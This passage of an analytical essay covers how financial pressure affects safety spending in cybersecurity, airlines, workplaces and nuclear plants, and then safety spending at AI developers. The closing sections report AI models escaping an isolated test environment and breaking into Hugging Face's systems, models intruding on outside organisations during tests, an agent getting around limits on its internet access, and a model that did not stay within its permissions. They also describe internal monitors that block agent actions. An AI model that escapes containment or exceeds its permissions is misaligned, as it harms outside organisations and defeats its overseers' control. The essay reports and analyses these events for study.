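| 5 | 5% | 68% | 100% |
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column resembles an accident that strikes one machine at random, so cutting the number of unpatched systems from ten to one removes nine-tenths of the risk. In the last column, the risk stays the same until every system is patched, then drops to zero. Most real intruders fall between the two, because each attempt takes time and may set off an alarm.

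A report that 99% of systems are patched is therefore less reassuring than a report that 99% of a refinery's inspections are complete. Equifax's security team did order staff to patch. Other firms may have been just as slow and escaped because hackers did not attack them, but Equifax was an obvious target because it held data on nearly half the US population.

The hackers who broke into Microsoft looked for ways around its defences, which a physical hazard such as pressurised gas does not do. They had also got into its corporate network in 2021, where Microsoft believes they were looking for information about how it manages identities and logins. When Microsoft disabled the stolen key in 2023, they almost immediately began sending fraudulent emails to try to regain access to the same mailboxes.

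The arithmetic used for Macondo's three barriers assumed that each failed independently. That assumption also breaks down against an adversary, because an intruder can study each barrier in turn and wait until there is a way through all of them. At Microsoft, the intruder combined an old key, which had limited use on its own, with a software flaw that was harmless without a key. The two would probably never have caused damage by accident.

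Past records are less informative for the same reason. A valve that has worked for ten years will probably work tomorrow, but ten years without a breach may mean only that no capable attacker had yet tried, and a newly discovered flaw in common software can expose thousands of firms overnight. However, Ebel and Mitra's model shows that a firm can deter hackers, which it cannot do with corrosion.

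Firms can limit the damage from security gaps they miss. Dividing the network would have kept the Equifax hackers away from much of the data, and a working certificate might have exposed them within days. Firms can take these measures without knowing where an intruder will enter, so they are especially valuable against someone looking for the one system that staff overlooked.

### When AI makes attacks cheaper

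Searching for neglected systems used to take skilled people many hours. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work of trying to break into about 30 organisations. A few attempts succeeded. If software can do the searching, an intruder can try more systems for the same money, which moves a firm towards the right-hand column of the table. Patching nine-tenths of its systems then protects the firm less than before, and finding the last few unpatched ones matters more.

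By 2026 firms were planning for attacks that use AI. Part of Equifax's annual security report, released in March 2026, covers using AI in the company's own defences and preparing for attackers who use it too. The report shows what one large target expects, but not how much AI has raised losses.

Cheaper attacks do not always mean that a firm should spend more. In the earlier example from Ebel and Mitra's model, the firm's best choice was to spend $6.88m, enough to make attacking unprofitable. If AI halved the cost of an attempt and changed nothing else, deterring the attacker would cost the firm $14.4m, more than the $10m it stands to lose. Its cheapest option would then be to spend nothing extra and accept a 96% chance of a breach.

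If AI also makes each dollar of security spending twice as effective, deterrence costs about $7.2m and is worthwhile again. The effect of AI on a firm therefore depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more, which may differ between firms. A bank can use AI to search its network for forgotten systems before an intruder does, but a small clinic may have nobody to act on what the search finds.

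A software supplier may be able to provide an adequate defence even when no single customer can afford one. Microsoft's flaw exposed organisations in several countries at once, and Microsoft's repair protected all of them at no cost to them. Such a repair can benefit customers as a whole by much more than it costs, but the supplier has a financial reason to make it only if it bears enough of their losses or expects to lose their business.

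## Statistical studies of financial pressure and safety

BP cut budgets for years before the Texas City explosion, and Boeing was trying to hold down the cost of the 737 MAX. Case studies like these cannot show whether cost-cutting makes disasters more likely, because they leave out firms that cut costs and had no disaster. If eight of ten firms with disasters had cut their maintenance budgets, but so had 80 of 100 similar firms without disasters, then disasters would be equally common among firms that made cuts and firms that didn't.

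| | Disaster | No disaster | Share with a disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut maintenance | 8 | 80 | 9.1% |
| Did not cut | 2 | 20 | 9.1% |

In this example, firms that cut maintenance are no more likely to have a disaster. If only 40 of the other 100 firms had made cuts, 16.7% of the firms that cut maintenance would have had a disaster, compared with 3.2% of those that didn't. An investigator who studied only the ten disasters would find the same evidence in both cases.

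Statistical studies avoid this problem, but firms under financial pressure differ from other firms in many ways, and researchers mostly have to count smaller accidents.

### Airline profits and accidents

US airlines are a good place to start because they must disclose their finances, even if they are privately owned, and federal investigators record their accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Earlier researchers had found little connection between profits and accidents, but they studied so few airlines over so few years that they could easily have missed one.

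Rose assumed that each flight carries a small risk of an accident and that this risk depends on the airline's finances and operating conditions:

expected accidents = number of flights × e^(bm + other factors).

Here m is the airline's operating margin, its profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue. The other factors include the average length of flights, the share of flights abroad, and whether the airline flies in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. Rose used the previous year's margin because the cost of an accident could reduce the same year's margin.

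She estimated b at −0.97, so a margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% fewer accidents to about 1% more.

The link between profit and safety became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the period. The same airline tended to have more accidents after a less profitable year than after a more profitable one. Differences in management that last for decades therefore cannot explain the link, even if good managers both make money and keep aircraft safe.

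The link was strongest at small airlines (fewer than 75,000 flights a year). The same rise in margin was associated with roughly 14–19% fewer accidents at these airlines in most versions of the analysis, but had no clear effect at the six largest. Rose suggests that regulators may watch large airlines more closely or that large airlines may find it easier to raise money. But there were too few accidents for her to rule out that the effect was the same for airlines of every size.

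Rose found a clearer difference in *incidents*, hazardous events that stop short of an accident. At small airlines, each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents between 1981 and 1986. Among large airlines, the most profitable reported more incidents, which may be partly because they reported more honestly, since airlines have some discretion over what they report. If struggling airlines hid more of their incidents, as seems plausible, the true effect at small airlines would be larger than her estimate.

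Later researchers mostly agree that financially weak airlines have more accidents. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, reached a similar conclusion with more data from the years after 1978, when the US government stopped controlling fares and routes. Noronha and Singal (2004) found the same pattern using airlines' bond ratings.

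### What airlines spend on maintenance

If cutting maintenance makes airlines less safe, airlines that spend more on maintenance should be safer. Most researchers cannot test this because firms do not usually publish or even track what they spend on safety. In *The Effect of Line Maintenance Activity on Airline Safety Quality*, Rhoades, Reynolds and colleagues (2005) examined maintenance spending at the major US airlines. They found that airlines that spent more did more *line maintenance*, the routine work on aircraft between flights, and had better safety overall.

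This is evidence for the missing step between profit and accidents, but a maintenance budget is a crude measure of prevention, as it was at Texas City. An airline with old aircraft may spend heavily on repairs and still be less safe than one with a new fleet. A better study would separate planned inspections from repairs and follow the same airline before and after a budget cut.

Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, instead studied pressures that affect all airlines at once. US airlines as a group had more accidents and incidents when fuel prices, interest rates or stock market volatility rose. An airline's mistakes can't raise the world price of fuel, so bad management is a less likely explanation for this pattern.

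Stamolampros also tested whether the cause was managers' decisions, represented by safety violations, or stress among staff, represented by employees' online reviews. The results favoured managers' decisions. But safety violations are themselves a sign of poor safety, so they would be expected to rise along with accidents. Expensive fuel can also affect safety without any cut in maintenance. For example, an airline may carry less spare fuel, which leaves its pilots with fewer choices if they have to divert.

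### Accidents near the profit target

Peter Madsen, of Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in data on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to a target estimated from its recent performance, and less likely when profits were far above or below it. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that profit deviated from the target. The 915 accidents in the data ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

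Madsen's result may explain why earlier studies disagreed. His estimate implies that an airline 20% above or below its target has about 14% less risk than one on target. A straight line fitted to equal numbers of airlines on both sides of the target will show no relationship between profit and safety. Safety will seem to improve with profit if most airlines in the sample are above target, and to get worse if most are below. Rose's model could not have detected this peak in risk, because it allowed risk only to rise or only to fall with profit.

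A shortage of money alone would not produce this peak. If airlines neglected safety because they could not afford it, the poorest airlines would have the most accidents.

Hidden cuts fit the evidence better, provided that managers get a particular benefit from reaching the target. Suppose analysts expect three companies to earn $1.00 a share. Each has 100 million shares and could save $2 million by postponing safety training, which would add two cents a share, ignoring tax. The first company is heading for 99 cents, the second for 80 cents and the third for $1.20. Postponing the training would lift the first above the target, but the second would still miss it and the third would beat it anyway.

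Investors can severely punish a firm that narrowly misses an earnings forecast. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel give the example of eBay, whose shares fell by 22% after it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent. Managers' incentive to cut spending peaks near the target only if falling short brings an additional penalty. Signal-jamming alone would not create that peak, because in Stein's model each extra dollar of profit raises the share price by the same amount.

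Madsen does not think managers consciously trade safety for profit. The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) reports that he based his work on the behavioural theory of the firm, in which organisations judge themselves against goals. He says people take risks to reach a goal even if they don't realise it. A pilot or mechanic could take such risks without a budget cut, so the peak cannot show whether anyone was hiding spending cuts from investors.

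### Injuries at firms that just meet forecasts

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) looked for the same peak across many industries. They matched companies' earnings to injury records that individual factories, shops and warehouses had sent to the safety regulator OSHA between 2002 and 2011. According to a summary of the study reposted by Metroforensics (2017), the sample contains 35,350 annual records from workplaces at 868 firms. The sample excludes financial firms and regulated industries.

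The researchers sorted companies into four groups: those that beat analysts' forecasts by more than two cents a share, those that met them or beat them by up to two cents, those that narrowly missed, and those that missed by more. After adjusting for other differences, injury rates were 5–15% higher in the second group. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives the unadjusted medians as 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in that group and 3.69 in the others.

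Caskey and Ozel could not observe safety budgets, so they used cuts in discretionary spending, a broad category that includes training and supervision. These cuts were associated with more injuries at firms that just met their forecasts. Injuries also rose by about 1% for each 10% increase in output per employee. People who work faster or longer may skip precautions or get too little rest.

The study sorts firms by their results, not by the pressure they faced, which is a weakness. A firm that cut safety spending and still missed its forecast by one cent belongs with the firms under pressure, but the study puts it in the comparison group. This could make the effect of pressure look smaller than it is. A sudden rush of orders might make the effect look larger, because it could help a firm reach its forecast while also causing injuries, even if managers had cut nothing.

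The effect was weaker where injuries cost the firm more. Among firms that just met their forecasts, workplaces in states with high workers' compensation premiums had injury rates 4.8% lower than those in states with low premiums. Workplaces with a large union presence had rates more than 6% lower. Firms that relied heavily on government contracts also had fewer injuries. Governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records, so these contractors can lose business when workers are injured.

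*Loss borne by others* predicts this, since firms take more care when they pay for more of the harm. But managers may also notice the cost of injuries more when it appears on an insurance bill, which would support *unseen benefit*. Caskey and Ozel favour something like the second interpretation.

Other researchers have found that pressure has similar effects on other kinds of harm. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which toxic releases were 15% higher when US firms were close to their forecasts. In a 2023 study, injury rates were 10% higher at firms targeted by short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls.

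A newer study suggests that this harm is greater at workplaces with a larger share of non-white workers. *When Companies Scramble to Meet Earnings Targets, Who Pays the Price?*, from the Foster School of Business, describes research by Seth Carnahan, MaryJane Rabier and Sarah McVay, which *The Accounting Review* has conditionally accepted. They compared workplaces with the same owner, in the same state, industry and year. When the owner was under pressure to meet forecasts, the likelihood of a detected safety or wage violation was 18% above the baseline where a quarter of frontline workers were non-white, and 54% above it where 60% were. They found no increase where the share was below a quarter.

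McVay's explanation is that managers can push harder on people who cannot afford to lose their jobs. If so, an average across a firm may hide a much larger effect at some of its sites. However, the study covers only violations that officials detected, and it estimates workers' race from census data on small areas.

### Firms that run short of cash

Lack of money may still be harmful despite a peak near the target. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examined injuries at 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6% higher the following year, and the rate of injuries serious enough to keep someone off work was 6.5% higher. Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries, but later debt did not, so injuries probably weren't causing the borrowing.

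Cohn and Wardlaw then found three events that changed how much cash a firm had but were unlikely to affect safety in any other way.

| Event | Firms affected | Expected effect on injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 2004 Congress temporarily cut the tax on profits brought home from abroad from 35% to 5.25% | Firms with foreign profits | Fewer |
| Lenders pulled back in 2007–08 | Firms that had to replace a lot of debt in 2008 | More |
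| Oil prices rose and fell between 2002 and 2009 | Businesses outside the oil industry whose owners also produced oil | Fewer when prices rose |

In the oil example, an oil company's factory still makes the same products when the price of oil rises, but its owner has more money to spend on it. Cohn and Wardlaw paired each affected workplace with a similar unaffected one and compared how injuries changed. The results broadly matched the predictions. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's cash flow would lower its injury rate by about 8–12%.

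The evidence from each event has its own weaknesses. The oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces at 19 firms, and the firms that had to replace debt in 2008 may have differed from the others in some way that mattered once the recession began. But the three events affected mostly different firms, so a single hidden flaw is unlikely to explain all the results.

Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations, perhaps because the threat of bankruptcy forces managers to run the firm with more discipline. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the 2003 study used a small sample and did not follow the same workplaces over time. A firm can also make work more dangerous without breaking a rule, for example by shortening a training course that no regulation requires.

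A cash shortage doesn't fit neatly into any of the four explanations for low spending. The managers may understand the risk, expect the firm to bear the loss and get full credit for preventing it. But if the firm must borrow at 30% interest, it will turn down a safety project that returns 20%. Its spending is adequate given its borrowing rate, though the same project would be worthwhile for a richer firm with identical equipment.

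Company buyouts allow a rough comparison between pressure from debt and pressure from quarterly forecasts. When a private-equity firm buys a listed company, it usually adds a lot of debt but frees the company from quarterly forecasts. If debt mattered more, safety should get worse. In research from 2020 described by the UCLA Anderson Review, safety at such companies improved over the two years after the buyout. Freedom from forecasts may therefore have outweighed the debt, although the new owners also wanted a clean safety record for when they sold the company.

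### Analysts as monitors

In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley and co-authors found that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, the opposite of what one might expect if analysts' forecasts encourage managers to neglect safety. Local analysts made more difference than distant ones. The relationship between analyst coverage and injuries was stronger at firms with weak internal governance and in industries with few union members, where outside scrutiny can add more. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors when more analysts were present.

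This result is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's, because an analyst who sets a target for this quarter's profit may also notice how the firm reaches it. A local analyst is more likely to hear about an accident at a factory, and in Stein's model managers stop making cuts if investors can see them. However, analysts may prefer to follow well-run firms, which may have fewer injuries for other reasons.

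Supervision within the firm seems to work less well when the supervisors are under the same pressure. Another 2020 study, described in the UCLA Anderson Review, found that workplaces that were easy to reach from headquarters normally had fewer violations, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet a forecast. This may be because visitors from headquarters can use their visits to demand faster production instead of checking safety.

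Airlines' aircraft purchases suggest that even when money is short, firms care about safety that outsiders can see. In research that BusinessDay describes, bad press about an aircraft model affected whether airlines bought or sold it, separately from how often it had crashed. The researchers thought airlines felt they had to consider both reputation and safety record, especially in lean times. Passengers can find out which model they are flying on, but not whether a mechanic had time to inspect it properly.

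### Nuclear plants sold to profit-seeking owners

From the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase their profits.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at reactors that were sold and reactors that were not. This removes the effect of changes common to all reactors, such as better technology or tougher national rules. Emergency shutdowns and fires became less frequent at the sold reactors. Regulators also took fewer serious enforcement actions against them, and their workers received less radiation.

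Catherine Hausman, an economist, thinks the main reason is that unsafe events stop a plant from earning money. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so its owner earns a large profit on each hour of electricity and loses it whenever the reactor stops. Suppose a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and earns $30 per megawatt-hour after paying for fuel. A ten-day shutdown then costs the owner $7.2m. A $1m repair pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a shutdown by about 14 percentage points. A utility that could recover its costs from customers had less reason to make such repairs.

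The reactors' output supports this account. After the sales, generation rose by about ten percentage points, and *Electricity Market Deregulation* (2019) confirmed the increase with more years of data. A reactor that runs for more hours has more opportunities to go wrong. If it used to run 80% of the time and now runs 90%, the same number of emergency shutdowns means 11% fewer per hour of operation.

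Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai disputed the finding on shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019). After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect. It was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019), in the same volume of the journal.

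An improvement that depends on two particular years is weak evidence that profit-seeking owners made shutdowns less frequent. But Lei and Tsai's criticism does not show that safety got worse, and it concerns shutdowns rather than fires or radiation. In a 2011 working paper of the same title, Hausman had claimed more cautiously that safety did not deteriorate and in some cases improved. The criticism weakens that claim less, and the claim still counts against the prediction that owners who seek more profit will neglect safety.

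A review of three deregulated industries, described in edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, found no widespread safety lapses in US aviation, US railways or British nuclear power. In aviation and rail, long-term safety improved after deregulation. Raghavan and Rhoades, by contrast, found that US airlines' accidents per departure had been rising since 1978, while Rose found no increase in risk from deregulation in data up to 1986. These studies cover different years and may not count the same events, so the long-run effect of deregulation is less clear than the short-run link between an airline's financial losses and its accidents.

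### Injuries, precursors and catastrophes

Most of these researchers studied injuries or precursors rather than catastrophes. The next table groups the main results by what the studies measured.

| What the study measured | Main results |
| --- | --- |
| Injuries | More at firms that just met forecasts (Caskey and Ozel) and at firms with more debt (Cohn and Wardlaw); fewer where more analysts followed the firm (*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*) |
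| Precursors | More incidents at less profitable small and medium-sized airlines (Rose) and near the profit target (BYU News); no clear worsening at reactors sold to profit-seeking owners (Hausman) |
| Fatal accidents | More at less profitable airlines (Rose) |

Injury rates are a poor guide to process safety, as BP found at Texas City. The injury studies do show that managers can sacrifice safety for short-term results, and managers willing to accept more cuts and falls may also be willing to postpone an alarm test. But financial pressure could also affect injuries and process safety differently, because faster work injures people directly, whereas a postponed alarm test may do no harm for years.

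Airlines provide the best evidence on severe accidents. Rose's data include about 120 fatal accidents. When she analysed these separately, the estimated effect of profit was larger than for all accidents together, though less precise. Researchers could not do the same with US nuclear plants because catastrophic accidents are too rare. If each reactor has a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic accident each year, 100 reactors have a 90% chance of running for ten years without one. Doubling the risk at every reactor lowers that chance only to 82%.

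Fewer emergency shutdowns do not necessarily mean a lower risk of catastrophe. An owner can reduce shutdowns by maintaining a reactor's pumps so that they don't fail, or by running the reactor with a suspected fault when it would be safer to stop and inspect it, which makes a serious accident more likely. The falls in fires, enforcement actions and radiation exposure suggest that the new owners mostly chose maintenance, though Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly.

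### When financial pressure helps

Financial pressure tends to lower safety when a cut saves money immediately and the resulting harm is delayed, is hard for outsiders to see, or falls on someone else. It can raise safety when a failure quickly stops the firm from earning money. Firms have the same reason to fix any fault that drives customers away, including one in an AI product.

Relative to its size, an airline usually loses much less from a crash than a power company loses from a long shutdown, because the airline's other aircraft keep flying. Stamolampros cites an estimate by Borenstein and Zimmerman that a crash reduced an airline's stock market value by only about 1% on average, or $4.5m, which is far less than the harm to passengers. The airlines' smaller losses could help explain why poor profits were associated with worse safety at airlines, while the pursuit of profit did no clear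 harm to safety at nuclear plants. The difference may also come from the reactors' wide profit margins or stricter regulation.

The same plant can contain both kinds of risk. Suppose the reactor's owner is considering two maintenance programmes, each costing $1m a year. One maintains a pump and lowers the yearly chance of a ten-day shutdown from 30% to 10%. The other maintains an emergency generator and lowers the yearly chance of a $20bn accident by one in 10,000.

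| | Loss averted for everyone | Loss averted for the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pump | At least $1.44m | $1.44m |
| Standby generator | $2m | $0.3m |

The owner gains little from the generator because the firm has only $3bn to lose. A profit-seeking owner will therefore maintain the pump and neglect the generator, even though the generator prevents more harm overall. Recorded shutdowns will fall by two-thirds, and anyone who judges the plant's safety by its shutdowns will conclude that the profit motive has improved it.

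A regulator can change this by ensuring that neglecting the generator also interrupts revenue. If inspectors have a 15% chance each year of finding a neglected generator and closing the plant for ten days, neglect costs the owner another $1.08m a year on average. Maintaining the generator is then worth $1.38m to the owner, who will pay for it. Hausman's explanation for the improvement depends on a regulator with this power, and she warns that her result might not hold if safety rules became less strict.

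The owner of a plant close to shutting for good has little future revenue to protect, so both the pump and the threat of a ten-day closure matter less. Hausman thinks such an owner might skip some repairs, which would make the regulator particularly important. Inspectors might have to order the repairs or require the owner to set aside the money while the plant is still profitable.

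## What is known about safety spending at AI developers

Rhoades and colleagues could compare airlines' maintenance spending with their safety because US airlines must disclose their finances. Nobody can yet do the same for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. None appears to have published an audited figure for spending on safety or alignment research, and no two have published figures that count the same things. The International AI Safety Report, which experts wrote for governments, noted in January 2025 that direct studies of the subject were lacking.

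A company has to give investors audited accounts before it sells them shares, but Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus it filed in June 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It also described the returns on that research as unclear. Safety research competes with model development for researchers, money and computing power. Investors therefore know that Anthropic faces this trade-off but cannot see how much it spends on safety, which is the condition for hidden cuts in Stein's model.

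Stein's model also requires managers to care about the share price. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi explains that one special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so a takeover is little threat to them. But the company has about $800bn of compute commitments and $131bn in hand, so it may well need to sell more shares. The blogger also thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If so, its managers may expect some investors to object to safety spending, and publishing the amount could bring pressure to cut it.

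### One week at Anthropic

The best public figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. The estimate covers one company for one week, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

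News outlets disagreed about what a second figure in the post, 12%, measured. The Indian Express reported it as safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported it as the share of all research compute used for AI-driven research, which would not be a measure of safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gave a range of 6–12% and described it as compute for safety monitoring, which is only one kind of safety work. The 6% figure is less disputed and so safer to use.

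It is a share of research compute, however, and Anthropic also uses compute to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of the company's compute spending. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) puts computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95bn for the first half of 2026. If 62–73% of this went on research, and safety took 6% of the research share throughout, safety compute would have cost roughly $330m to $390m in six months, or 2.0–2.4% of revenue. This is a rough guess, because some of the compute that paying customers did not use may have served other users instead of research. It also leaves out salaries.

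Compute is also an uneven measure of effort. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers for signs of deception uses hardly any, while a large training run uses a great deal. Safety research can also be hard to tell from capability research, as Gan notes. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer and easier to sell. If a developer spent 6% of its research compute on work that was clearly safety research and 10% on work like this, its safety share could be 6% or 16%, depending on how it classified the second group.

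### Papers, staff and monitoring

Counting published papers avoids relying on a company's own accounts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis from January 2026, tried to measure the share of developers' publications that concern safety. Its author wants that share to be very high, but warned that the measure is a doubtful guide to what the companies do.

The warning is justified, because developers have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret. A company with 900 capability projects and 100 safety projects might publish 10% of the first group and 80% of the second. Safety would then make up 47% of its papers but only 10% of its projects. If the company became more secretive about capabilities, safety's share of its papers could rise even if it had cut safety research.

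Staff numbers could help compare safety spending, but only if developers classified people in the same way. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. That total includes salespeople, lawyers and engineers whose work may be partly about safety.

Developers also use compute to monitor their own AI systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes a system that OpenAI uses for its riskiest work and will not charge customers for. The 20% applies only to the work the system covers, so if the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's compute, it would add 5% to the total.

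Anthropic has published some results of its monitoring. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and around 50 of those reached a person.

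Blocked actions, like leaks at a chemical plant, happen often enough to calculate a monthly rate. But that rate could rise either because agents misbehaved more often or because the monitor caught more of their misbehavior. The rate also excludes anything the monitor missed.

### What a larger share might buy

Gan cites a 2024 proposal that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% looks small beside that, although it is a share of compute rather than money. Whether 6% is adequate depends on what additional spending would achieve, which one might estimate using Gan's model.

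In the model, a developer divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. It starts with 50%, 5% and 45%, and takes 18 months to go from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies the risk of disaster at every later moment by e^(−S). The disaster is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At a safety share s, knowledge accumulates at the rate

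0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/5%)) per month.

At the starting share of 5% of compute, a year of safety research cuts later risk to 36% of what it would have been without that knowledge. At 14.8%, it cuts the risk to 25%. Almost tripling the compute therefore speeds up learning by only 36%, because half the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

Gan assumes a 75% chance of disaster if the shares stay at their starting levels. Moving the extra compute from customers to safety cuts this to 58%, and customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have had over the 18 months. Using more of that compute early, when the knowledge gained can still protect against most of the later risk, cuts the chance to 51% with the same loss of service. If the initial chance is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

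The developer could instead take the compute from capability research, which would cause about three days' delay for each percentage point moved. Which source would mean the smaller loss depends partly on how much the developer already spends on research, since moving one point matters less when research has a large share. Using Anthropic's accounts, Gan finds that the company would lose less by taking the compute from capability research.

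Spending only 5% on safety would be very hard to defend if these numbers were right, but nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan derived the figure of 0.086 from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a research group, that requiring developers to make a case for their systems' safety would reduce a 75% chance of disaster to 40%. Gan, not the group, assumed that this requirement was equivalent to a year-long pause. Someone who thinks safety research achieves much less could accept every equation and still conclude that 5% is enough.

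### Two promises

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to align AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. This was a fixed amount, while the company's total compute was growing. If the total doubled every six months, as Anthropic's compute spending roughly did in the year to mid-2026, the pledged amount would equal 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two.

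The team responsible may not have received even that. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned in May 2024 and complained that "shiny products" had taken priority over safety. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the compute it was promised. OpenAI had not published how it divided its compute, so outsiders could not check this claim.

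In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. The airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model had a similar reason not to screen bags if other airlines didn't. The change would be easier to defend if Anthropic also committed to pausing whenever its rivals did.

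By October, Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to its public prospectus. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down further only if the rest of the industry does.

### After the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code and models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the Hugging Face break-in "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally." In the following months both companies diverted time or staff to prevention.

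| What came first | What the developer did |
| --- | --- |
| The Hugging Face break-in, and worrying test results for an unreleased model called Astra | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| Intrusions by its own models during tests | Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work |
| An agent got around limits on its internet access during training | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models |
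| Internal tests of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the planned October release |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's explanation of its August pause: "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling." OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error, on models it meant to release. It used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. The pause was a form of preventive spending, and its cost depended on how much revenue it delayed.

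Resources followed visible incidents, at least in timing, but the August pause had two causes. Constantin reports that the second was an internal test on 7 August, after which OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. We cannot tell whether OpenAI would have paused because of that test alone.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest counterexample to the idea that developers respond only to visible damage. OpenAI held the model back after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its permissions, and before it had harmed any customer. But this was about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's staff and the public were unusually alert to this kind of failure. A developer that held back a profitable model after several years without a major incident would be better evidence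 that internal warnings are enough.

The changes also concentrated on the kind of failure that had just happened. Stronger barriers, closer monitoring and more security engineers make it harder for an agent to break into another company. They do less to produce a model that would not try to break in even if it could, which is the aim of alignment research. Anthropic's 150 engineers were just under 3% of its staff, but this share cannot be added to the 6% of compute because the two figures do not both measure spending on alignment.

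By November OpenAI was describing more permanent arrangements. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff use a model, and further safeguards after release. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These arrangements are better evidence of lasting investment than a two-week pause, provided that OpenAI keeps them after the incidents are no longer fresh in people's minds.

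### Drift or learning

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers already resemble organisations that went on to have disasters. They draw on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the 737 MAX crashes. From these cases and earlier research, they take four mechanisms and look for each in AI development.

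| Mechanism | In the earlier disasters | At AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production pressure | After repeated delays to Challenger's launch, engineers who urged caution had to prove that it was unsafe | Competition makes a safety test that delays a release look like an obstacle |
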